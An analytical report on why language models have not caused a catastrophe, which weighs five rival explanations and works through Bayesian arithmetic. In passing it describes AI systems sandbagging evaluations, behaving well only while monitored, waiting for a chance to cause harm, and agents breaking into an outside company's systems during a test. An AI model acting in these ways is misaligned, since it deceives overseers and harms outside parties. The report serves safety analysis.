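# Why Language Models Have Not Yet Caused a Catastrophe: Rival Explanations and How to Test Them

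## What the record of language model deployment contains

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and they power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers and legislators have warned that the models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a ruinous cyberattack or escape their operators' control. More than a billion people now have access to them. There has been plenty of harm, but no publicly known incident has done damage on the scale of those warnings. Some people read this history as evidence that the models are safe. Others think it shows only that the models have been too weak, or too closely watched, to do much damage. The disagreement matters because these explanations lead to different forecasts for the next, more capable models.

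### Models, agents and two sources of harm

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the program uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's prediction of the next word. After this stage, the model can continue a ransom note as well as it can a recipe. In later stages, the developer supplies examples of good answers, then has the model produce its own answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score. The procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture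 a pathogen, the refusal usually comes from this later training and not from a rule that a programmer wrote. Developers often add separate filters as well.

Engineers design how a model learns but do not directly design its behaviour, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He adds that what the model has learned is complex and opaque, which makes hidden intentions hard to detect or rule out. Developers find out how a model behaves largely by trying it, which is one reason a record of use is useful evidence.

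An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web, run code or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop can run for minutes or days. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's command takes effect at once unless the operator has built in an approval step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

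Language models can cause harm through misuse, in which a person wants to do damage and a model helps, or through misalignment, in which a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a misaligned agent told to score well on a test might break into the place where the answers are stored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names both as things to protect against in released models. Fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. A model that always did exactly what its user meant would pose no danger of misalignment towards that user, but it would also help a user who wanted to poison someone.

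### Where the line for catastrophe falls

"Catastrophe" needs a fixed meaning, or any bad event can move in and out of the category to suit an argument. California supplies a usable one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

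- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

Either outcome has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

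The act excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which a model, combined with other software, did not materially contribute.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definition almost word for word and specifies that a fall in share value is not damage to property. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster,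 confirms that the definitions match.

Both states began with a threshold higher than 50. The original New York bill set it at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, and an earlier California State Assembly analysis gives more than 100 for California. The figure of 50 is a political settlement, but the lower threshold is the better choice here because it makes the claim that nothing has crossed it harder to defend.

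In the rest of this report, a catastrophe is a single incident in which a language model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. This definition keeps the statute's exclusions but drops its 10^26 training-compute floor and its list of three acts. A catastrophe involving a small model that anyone can download, or a model that gave fatally wrong instructions to chemical plant staff, would count just as much against the claim that nothing has gone badly wrong. The exclusion for lawful federal activity leaves out lawful American military use of language models. Including that use would make it harder to determine whether the record contains a catastrophe.

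As of late 2026, no publicly known incident attributed to a language model meets this threshold. The evidence comes from journalism and companies' own disclosures, because there is no official count yet. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. California's office must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public-records laws.

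Much serious harm falls below the threshold. Parents in the United States have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Criminals have used models for fraud and extortion, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk and leaves aside more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The threshold also applies only to single incidents, so a thousand deaths from a thousand separate conversations would not meet it.

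Some of the smaller events are precursors, which share early steps with a catastrophe but stop short of one. The break-in of July 2026 is a precursor because unauthorised entry into an outside company's systems is also an early step towards a destructive autonomous cyberattack. A chatbot's invented legal citation is a failure but not a precursor, because it is not a step towards any particular catastrophe.

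### How much exposure the record represents

OpenAI began selling developers access to its models in June 2020. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* dates the launch of ChatGPT to 30 November 2022, so the record of mass use is four years old. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, not counting rival products.

The number of users is a poor measure of exposure to catastrophe. Nearly all of their conversations concern tasks such as homework, recipes and spreadsheets, and could not have led to fifty deaths whatever the model had written. The relevant cases are the few conversations in which someone sought help with serious violence, and the sessions in which an agent had access to something valuable. A count of weekly users doesn't show how many there were of either. Agents are especially hard to count because one person can run many copies of a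 model at once and leave them working overnight.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. These companies are surely ahead of the average firm, so their figures do not represent business at large. They do show that agents already do much of the work of building later models, where mistakes could matter a great deal.

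Such internal use belongs in the record, even though SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties. The July incidents that Transformer describes involved models the public never had, and one of the incidents still harmed an outside company.

Another reason to discount the four years is that they are the age of a product whose models keep changing. Developers now replace their best model every few months, so the most capable model at any moment is among those with the shortest history of use. Most of the record without a catastrophe comes from models that nobody would now call dangerous.

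### What people have argued from the record

OpenAI has made the fullest case for releasing models to learn about their safety. About two years after it first opened its models to developers, the company reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have, and that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* drew on this experience to propose a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. It argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives institutions time to adapt and lets people make mistakes while the stakes are still low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added that theory cannot predict every problem, so developers have to test systems in the real world.

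The argument assumes that dangerous failures appear first in a mild form and that whatever fixes the mild form will keep working in stronger models. A small dispute over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, concerns how to tell whether such assumptions hold. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over some months, and nothing terrible followed. OpenAI later described its caution as disproportionate to the model's apparent power and attributed it to its expectation at the time that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release, replied that the caution was warranted at the time and entirely consistent with gradual deployment. Both sides accept that GPT-2 did no great harm, but that outcome cannot settle whether OpenAI was right to withhold it.

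In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the second assumption. He argued that a phase change can occur between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He also argued that developers will respond too late if capabilities grow exponentially and they respond only to effects they can already see.

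In 2026, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, used what it had seen to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and the episode does fit that theory, since restricted use revealed a failure that was then repaired. But it also supports the other side, because good results on the earlier tests had not guaranteed that the model would behave well in use. Writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candour of the account. He thinks the method can work if developers use it to find the underlying fault, but will cause trouble later if they patch one symptom after another.

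On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. The essay proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proposes that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. A record without catastrophes from weaker models would not by itself show this.

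The best-known warning against trusting a safety record predates all of these systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined automated systems spreading through transport, industry and the armed forces over the following decades. Early accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a military drone killing civilians, lead critics to call for restraint. But the accidents come from errors of judgement, which become rarer as the systems get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter machines are safer. By the time researchers approach an AI of human level or beyond, the people who warned of danger have been wrong so often that nobody listens. The new system behaves impeccably in every test because good behaviour serves its purposes while it is weak, and it stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win.

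Bostrom argues that greater intelligence may make a system safer up to some level and more dangerous beyond it, in which case the trend so far would point in the wrong direction. His story shows that a long and improving record can precede disaster, but it gives no reason to think that any existing model is behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm. The record of 2026 also does not follow the story very closely. In the story, mishaps become rarer as the machines improve, whereas OpenAI's more capable internal models failed in ways that its existing tests had not caught. Bengio makes a simpler criticism that does not depend on a scheming machine. He observes that people who see no cause for worry often talk as though AI will stay at its present level of ability.

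There are five rival explanations for why language models have not yet caused a catastrophe. Several can be true at once, and the correct explanation may differ between bioweapons and cyberattacks.

- The capability explanation: models could not have carried out or enabled a catastrophe, even if they or their users had tried.
- The disposition explanation: models could have done so, but training left them unwilling to cause or assist one.
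- The safeguards explanation: filters, containment, monitoring or people stopped attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.
- The autonomy explanation: people rarely gave models the permissions, the running time or the control of high-stakes systems that a catastrophe would need.
- The detection explanation: failures did occur, and nobody noticed them, traced them to a model or reported them.

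## The five explanations defined

### When a factor carries weight

A factor helps explain the quiet record (the history of deployment without a known catastrophe) if a catastrophe would have been markedly more likely had that factor alone been absent. A factor can be present for years without meeting this test. For example, a company might filter questions about pathogens but prevent no disaster, because the model behind the filter lacked the knowledge to help anyone cause one.

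Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, apply a similar test to disasters that do happen. They count AI systems as the cause if the disaster would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. For a disaster that didn't happen, the test means imagining one change to the past four years and leaving everything else as it was. The change differs from one explanation to the next:

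- Capability: the models have the skills that a catastrophe requires.
- Disposition: the models have only the skills they really had, but training has not made them unwilling to use those skills for serious harm.
- Safeguards: nobody filters, contains, monitors or reviews what the models do.
- Autonomy: operators give the models wide permissions, long running times and control of high-stakes systems such as power grids.

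The detection explanation is not on this list because it does not involve anything preventing a catastrophe. It needs a separate test.

A model's skills include whatever it can do with scaffolding, the software that a determined user could have built around it. Clymer and colleagues warn that a developer's testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task, so a model may be more capable when other people use it than it was in the developer's tests.

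Several factors can matter at once. Suppose people make 1,000 serious requests for help with a weapon. The model's training leads it to refuse nine in ten of them, and a separate filter catches nine in ten of the answers it does give, so ten requests succeed. Removing either factor would let 100 succeed, ten times as many, provided the filter still catches nine in ten when it works alone.

But if the refusals and the filter had both been perfect, removing either one would have changed nothing, and the test would credit neither. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) illustrates this problem with a castaway. Two companies each send a rescue boat, and the castaway can board only one, but either boat would have been enough. The paper proposes taking protections in order and estimating how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. The equivalent, when explaining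 why no catastrophe has happened, is to remove both factors together and credit the pair. Trained refusals may be like the unused boat, because they have not had to prevent a weapon if the model could not have helped to build one anyway.

The answer may also depend on the pathway, meaning the chain of steps from a deployed model to a catastrophe. A person who wants a biological weapon could take advice from a chatbot and do the laboratory work by hand. The chatbot needs no permissions for this, so the autonomy explanation barely applies. An autonomous cyberattack, however, requires an agent with network access and time to work, so operators' limits could matter a great deal.

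Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, further narrow the possible explanations. Clymer and colleagues treat arguments from control measures and from a model's good conduct as depending on outsiders being unable to obtain the weights. Only the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is meant to hold after the weights are published. If criminals could have used an open-weight model for some pathway and didn't succeed, the developer's filters cannot be the reason. The model's trained refusals can be the reason only if nobody trained them away.

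### Cases on the boundaries

A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, or it may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) argues that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this account, a model that holds back still has the capability, so the capability explanation is false for that model.

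Sandbagging supports the disposition explanation only if the reluctance behind it also governs what the model does outside the test. A model might hide its skill at writing malware so that the developer releases it with fewer restrictions, and then write malware for anyone who asks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this kind of concealment from quietly doing poor work on tasks that safety depends on, such as reviewing code for security holes. A model could do either and still be willing to cause harm.

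It is hard to establish that a model is sandbagging, or performing below its true ability, because the tester may not know what that ability is (*Propensities Please*, 2026). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train a set of models, some of them to underperform, and asked another team to identify the underperformers. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

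Clinical neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether a patient is faking a memory problem. A patient who cannot answer scores at chance, but one who avoids the right answers scores below chance, which shows that they know them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models did not score below chance, because they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

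A model can also fail to show an ability without hiding it. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three leading models produced 300 ordinary answers, none of which framed a solution in non-causal terms. When the researchers asked directly for such solutions, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 attempts. The researchers added this check afterwards and had not preregistered it, but that matters little for showing that the models had the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. For example, a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding only because the wording of the question confused her.

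The early studies of sandbagging show that models can hold back when they have a reason to, but they are weak evidence that models in ordinary use do so unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the researchers had set the models up to sandbag. In one study they told the model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might be dangerous, and in another they told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment.

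**Refusals and filters.** A user whose question goes unanswered often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate program blocked its reply. Clymer and colleagues treat trained good conduct and filters as different kinds of protection. The test is whether a copy of the weights running on another computer, without the company's filter, would still refuse. If it would, the refusal counts as disposition, and if it would answer, the protection was a safeguard. Many developers also place written instructions ahead of every conversation. These are safeguards, since the copy would lack them, but they work only on a model disposed to follow them.

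Erasing knowledge is harder to classify. Developers can try to make a model forget what it has learned about biological weapons, and Clymer and colleagues list this among control measures. But a model that has truly lost the knowledge cannot help even if it tries, so under the definitions here its case counts toward the capability explanation, even though a safety team removed the knowledge. If the erasure is shallow, the model may still have the knowledge. Taylor and colleagues warn that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill can accidentally teach a model to underperform.

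**Good behaviour under observation.** Many drivers would like to speed and refrain because of the law. Clymer and colleagues use this comparison for AI systems that behave well because they might get caught. Their condition for good behaviour is

U(default) > U(unacceptable) × [1 − P(caught)] + U(caught) × P(caught)

Here U is how much the system values an outcome, and P(caught) is the probability that someone catches it if it uses its best strategy for doing harm. The left side is the value of behaving, and the right side is the expected value of trying to misbehave. Suppose the system assigns a value of 0.9 to behaving, 1 to getting away with misconduct and 0 to getting caught. Misconduct then has the higher expected value only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

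Clymer and colleagues classify good behaviour that depends on monitoring as trustworthiness. Under the counterfactual test, it belongs under safeguards, because the system would misbehave if the monitoring disappeared and its preferences stayed the same. The safeguards explanation therefore has to cover attempts that monitoring deterred as well as attempts that it blocked. This makes the explanation harder to check, because a deterred model leaves no blocked attempts in the logs, and its logs can look just like those of a model that has no harmful preferences. Deterrence may also explain why a model behaves well during a test that it recognises.

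Some systems might wait to cause harm until they could plausibly succeed. Their good conduct in the meantime would not support the disposition explanation, because they would be harmless only for lack of an opportunity. They could lack one because of their own weakness, a safeguard or missing permissions.

**Clumsy attempts and missing permissions.** Suppose an agent working in a water company's offices tries to shut down the pumps. Its commands are badly formed, and its account has no access to the control system anyway. In ordinary speech, it "cannot" shut them down, but that word covers two different obstacles, the clumsy attempt and the missing permission. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) gives the example of a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter however strong or skilled they are in other respects.

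If the agent's commands would have worked had the company given it access, the missing permission was decisive. If they would still have failed, the missing permission does not explain the failure by itself, and the next step is to consider a more skilful agent without access. If that agent would have found a way in, the capability explanation helps account for the failure. If it would have stayed locked out, the lack of skill and the lack of access were each enough to stop the original agent, and the failure should be attributed to the two together.

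The autonomy explanation also overlaps with the safeguards explanation, since a sandbox and a missing password can stop the same command. An agent had little autonomy if its operator never gave it access to the pumps because its job was to answer letters, but it met a safeguard if it tried to exceed its access and was stopped by a barrier built for that purpose. Companies often set permissions both to suit the agent's job and to block unauthorized actions, and the distinction is then partly a matter of convention.

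### Why the detection explanation is different

According to the detection explanation, a catastrophe has occurred but is missing from the record. The other four explanations are reasons why none occurred. Better detection would not have made a past catastrophe more likely, so the test for the detection explanation has to concern what people know. The test is whether the record would contain a catastrophe if investigators had noticed every serious failure, traced it to its causes and reported it. If it would, the detection explanation is correct for the pathway that led to that catastrophe, and the other four do not apply there. They could still explain the absence of catastrophes on other pathways.

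Fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage would be difficult to hide, but a model's part in causing them would be easier to hide. The public might know about a ruinous attack on a hospital network without anyone outside the gang responsible knowing that a model had written the code.

In a weaker version of this explanation, the unseen events were only precursors. There really has been no catastrophe in that case, and some other factor stopped the precursors from becoming one. But anyone who counts only the known precursors will underestimate how often things went wrong.

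### Candidates outside the five

The five explanations concern models and how people deploy them. Other factors could also explain why no catastrophe has been recorded, and anyone who argues for good disposition by ruling out the other four explanations would have to rule out these factors too.

One possible explanation is chance. Cappelen and colleagues mention incredible good luck, in which powerful AI systems happen to go wrong every time they try to destroy humanity. They consider this increasingly unlikely over the long run, since the luck would have to keep holding. But they have thousands of years in mind, and four years require much less luck. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe was modest, its absence so far needs no special explanation.

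Another explanation is that few people want to commit mass murder, and fewer still have the patience, money and skill to attempt it. This applies only to misuse, because a misaligned agent needs no malicious user. As before, the test is whether a catastrophe would have been markedly more likely if many more people had wanted one. If someone wants to do harm but never asks a model for help because the company might call the police, monitoring has deterred them, so that case falls under safeguards.

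The last explanation is ordinary resilience. Software companies patch holes, hospitals keep backups, banks reverse fraudulent payments, and public health agencies trace outbreaks. Unlike safeguards, these defences act on the damage or the target and would exist without language models. They also affect how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. A model that cannot break into a patched network might wreck an unpatched one, in which case the patches help explain why no catastrophe has happened. The model's lack of skill may also be part of the explanation, since a better attacker might have beaten the patches.

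### Two taxonomies that look forward

Other researchers have made similar lists to ask whether future systems will be safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that could appear in a safety case, a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases to inform major decisions.

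Clymer and colleagues introduce their four categories by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant.
- Control: the robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal.
- Deference: the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe.

An inability argument is that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so under the restrictions placed on it. A trustworthiness argument is that it would not do so even if it could. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers say the system is safe. The authors expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems improve. Buhl and colleagues expect a similar shift from arguments based on weak capabilities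 to arguments based on safeguards and good behaviour.

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one premise to fail. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so. Under alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, some powerful systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

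The authors treat the stories as four layers of protection and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has an even chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. The harms they consider are far above the threshold used here, since even the lesser outcome they call a catastrophe involves millions of deaths. Only their list of reasons carries over, and the match is imperfect.

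| Explanation of the quiet record | Safety-case category | Survival story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Inability | Technical plateau, but a plateau has to last |
| Disposition | Trustworthiness | Alignment, in part |
| Safeguards | Control | Oversight |
| Autonomy | Control, in part | None |
| Detection | None | None |
| Chance | None | Good luck, as an edge case |
| Few people who want mass harm | None, though testers must judge attackers' motivation | None |
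| Ordinary resilience | None | None |
| None | Deference | None |
| None | None | Cultural plateau |

The alignment and disposition explanations differ on misuse. Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity could survive AI systems that merely lack any goal of destroying it, such as systems that care only about obscure mathematics. But a model with no interest in harming anyone might still help a user who wants to. To account for the absence of misuse, the disposition explanation therefore also requires that training has left models unwilling to assist.

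Only some limits on autonomy count as control measures. Isolating a system in a sandbox does, but many models have had little autonomy because a customer wanted a chatbot or a manager did not trust software to make payments. In a safety case, such facts would appear among the assumptions about where and how people will use the system. They are easy to overlook there, and a customer can change them without any action by the developer.

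Deference has no counterpart among the five explanations because it is a reason to believe that a system is safe and does nothing to make it safe. The cultural plateau is missing because no lasting ban on more capable AI has taken effect. If one had, the record would have looked the same as under the capability explanation, because the ban would have kept models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The two kinds of list also differ in whether they can rely on a lack of attempts to do harm. In a safety case's control argument, the developer assumes that some users and models will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and must show that they would fail. Explaining the past doesn't require this assumption. If nobody competent made a serious attempt, that may be enough to explain why no catastrophe has happened yet, even though a developer could not safely count on it when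 releasing the next model.

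## Why a quiet record cannot choose among the explanations

A catastrophe requires several things at once: a model with enough access, an attempt to do serious harm, the skill to carry it out, and safeguards that fail to stop it. If any one of these is rare enough, catastrophes will be rare too, and the record will look much the same whichever one is rare.

### The rate as a product

For a given pathway, the average number of catastrophes per year can be written as

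rate = n × d × k × f

where

- n is the number of openings per year, meaning occasions on which a model has enough permissions, running time and access for a catastrophe to be possible
- d is the chance that, in such an opening, the model attempts a catastrophe or goes along with a user who is attempting one
- k is the chance that the attempt is competent, so that it would succeed if nothing stopped it
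- f is the chance that safeguards fail to stop a competent attempt.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the real world. The illustrative numbers below describe four imaginary worlds, and a different factor keeps the rate low in each.

| World | n | d | k | f | Catastrophes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Disposition | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
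| Safeguards | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the capability world, models make 1,000 attempts a year, but only one in 10,000 is competent. In the disposition world, every attempt is competent, but models make only one every ten years. In the safeguards world, models make 100 competent attempts a year, and safeguards stop all but one in 10,000. In the autonomy world, models are skilled and often willing, and safeguards are mediocre, but models get only one opportunity a year.

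All four worlds have an average of one catastrophe per century. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate r, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). For three years at a rate of 0.01, that is e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. (Counting three years, and not the four since ChatGPT's launch, makes some allowance for how little the earliest chatbots could do.)

The likelihood ratio for two explanations is the probability of the observation under one divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the ratio is 0.97 divided by 0.97, or 1, for every pair of worlds. Someone who thought the safeguards explanation three times as likely as the capability explanation before looking at the record should still think so afterwards.

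The conclusion still holds if the four worlds have somewhat different rates. If the disposition world had a rate of 0.1 a year, three quiet years would have a probability of 0.74, and the record would favour the capability world by only 1.3 to 1. In general, if two explanations each make a quiet record at least 50% likely, the record can't favour either over the other by more than 2 to 1. Any serious explanation should come close to meeting that condition, because one that made a quiet record much less likely would hardly explain it.

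The worlds produce different outcomes when conditions change. The next table first sets k to 1 in every world, so that every attempt is competent, and then also raises n to 10,000 in the autonomy world. The other three worlds already have that many openings.

| World | Original rate | With k = 1 | With k = 1 and n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Disposition | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
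| Safeguards | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

A rate of 100 a year is about two catastrophes a week. Forecasters in the disposition world and the capability world could look at the same record and predict that more skilled models will be as harmless as the old ones. The forecaster in the disposition world would be right, but the one in the capability world could be disastrously wrong.

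Even measuring d directly would not confirm the disposition explanation, because the chance of an attempt would also be low if hardly any users wanted to kill people, whatever training had done to the model.

### What three quiet years rule out

The record is still evidence against a very dangerous world. At a rate of one catastrophe a year, the chance of three quiet years is only about 5%, so a quiet record is about 19 times as likely in each of the four worlds as in that one. Someone who began with even odds between yearly rates of 0.01 and 1 should end up about 95% confident in the lower rate. The record is much weaker evidence against more moderate rates.

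| Catastrophes per year | Probability of three quiet years | Odds by which the record favours a rate of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 19 to 1 |

These figures limit the product of the four factors but don't determine any one of them. If someone's best guesses for n, d, k and f multiply to 100 a year, at least one is badly wrong, but the record can't show which.

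Astronomers and philosophers face a similar problem in explaining why we see no sign of alien life. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argued that the lifeless space around us shows that dead matter very rarely gives rise to life that expands across the universe, so something must filter out nearly all the candidates. He noted that the standard accounts from biology, astronomy, physics and social science together predict a much smaller filter, so at least one of them must be wrong. But he left open how far along the filter humanity already is. The essay *Where are they* also separates the filter's strength from its location, which could be in our distant past or still ahead of us.

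The record is more useful if the other factors can be measured independently. If investigators established that there were 100 competent attempts a year, as in the safeguards world, then safeguards that missed one in a hundred would have allowed about one catastrophe a year, and the chance of three quiet years would have been only 5%. The record would then be good evidence that the safeguards missed fewer than one in a hundred. Without a count of competent attempts, the same three years are compatible with safeguards that stop nothing, because there may have been no competent attempts.

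### When a missing event counts as evidence

An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood, and it applies to events that don't happen as well as those that do. It is a better rule than the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than a catastrophe would be, much as a missing fossil is weaker evidence than a found one. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, animals intermediate between them must once have existed. But few animals leave fossils, and people have found only some of those fossils. Finding an intermediate would therefore be strong evidence of a common ancestor, while failing to find one is only slight evidence against it. Similarly, the chance of at least one catastrophe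 in three years is 26% at a rate of 0.1 a year and 3% at a rate of 0.01. A catastrophe in that time would have favoured the higher rate by almost 9 to 1, whereas the absence of one favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find it. He argues that scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any, and that these appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Researchers could sensibly use the quiet record in the same way, as a reason to find out whether anyone competent tried to cause a catastrophe, even though the record can't show whether anyone did.

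All the arithmetic so far assumes that people would have noticed a catastrophe and traced it to a model. We can include the detection explanation by multiplying the rate by q, the chance that they would do both. If there is one catastrophe a year (for instance, n = 10,000, d = 0.1, k = 0.01 and f = 0.1) and q is 0.01, the rate of known catastrophes is 0.01 a year, and the probability of three quiet years is again 0.97. The odds of 19 to 1 against a rate of one a year therefore hold only if q is close to 1. But a q as low as 0.01 is hard to believe for events this large, even if investigators often missed the model's part.

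Some writers go further and distrust any record of survival, because nobody would be left to observe a history in which everyone died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes a similar point about cosmic disasters, since any observer will find that their species has survived so far.

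This worry about observer selection does not apply to catastrophes as defined here, because an incident that killed sixty people, or six thousand, would leave billions alive to report it. Observer selection could matter only for events that kill everyone, or nearly everyone, and it may not matter even there. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a man named Jack on Earth, where supervolcanoes could have ended all life, and a woman named Jill on Mars, who was never in danger. Both know Earth's geological history. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has. This seems right to me, since a low rate of fatal eruptions makes Jack's survival more probable.

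A more ordinary kind of selection can still mislead. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the same would be true of living centenarians on any diet. If he had picked ten young people at random and watched them all reach 100, that would have been good evidence. A record of every deployed model resembles the second study, but a record of only publicly released models is closer to the first, because developers hold back some models for misbehaving. It would omit the OpenAI models behind the break-in of July 2026.

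### Chance and short exposure

The lack of a catastrophe so far may not need a barrier or any other special explanation. A true rate of 0.1 a year, or one catastrophe a decade on average, would alarm most people. Yet at that rate, three years without a catastrophe would be the most likely result, with a probability of 74%. The probability of seeing none would fall to 5%, the level at which scientists conventionally reject a hypothesis, only after about 30 years. At a rate of 0.01 a year, it would take about 300 years.

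Chance can therefore serve as the null hypothesis, kept until the evidence makes it implausible. In the modest version, the rate of catastrophes is moderate and none has happened yet. In a less believable version, the rate is one a year or more and the world has been lucky. The record is evidence against the second version but hardly any evidence against the first.

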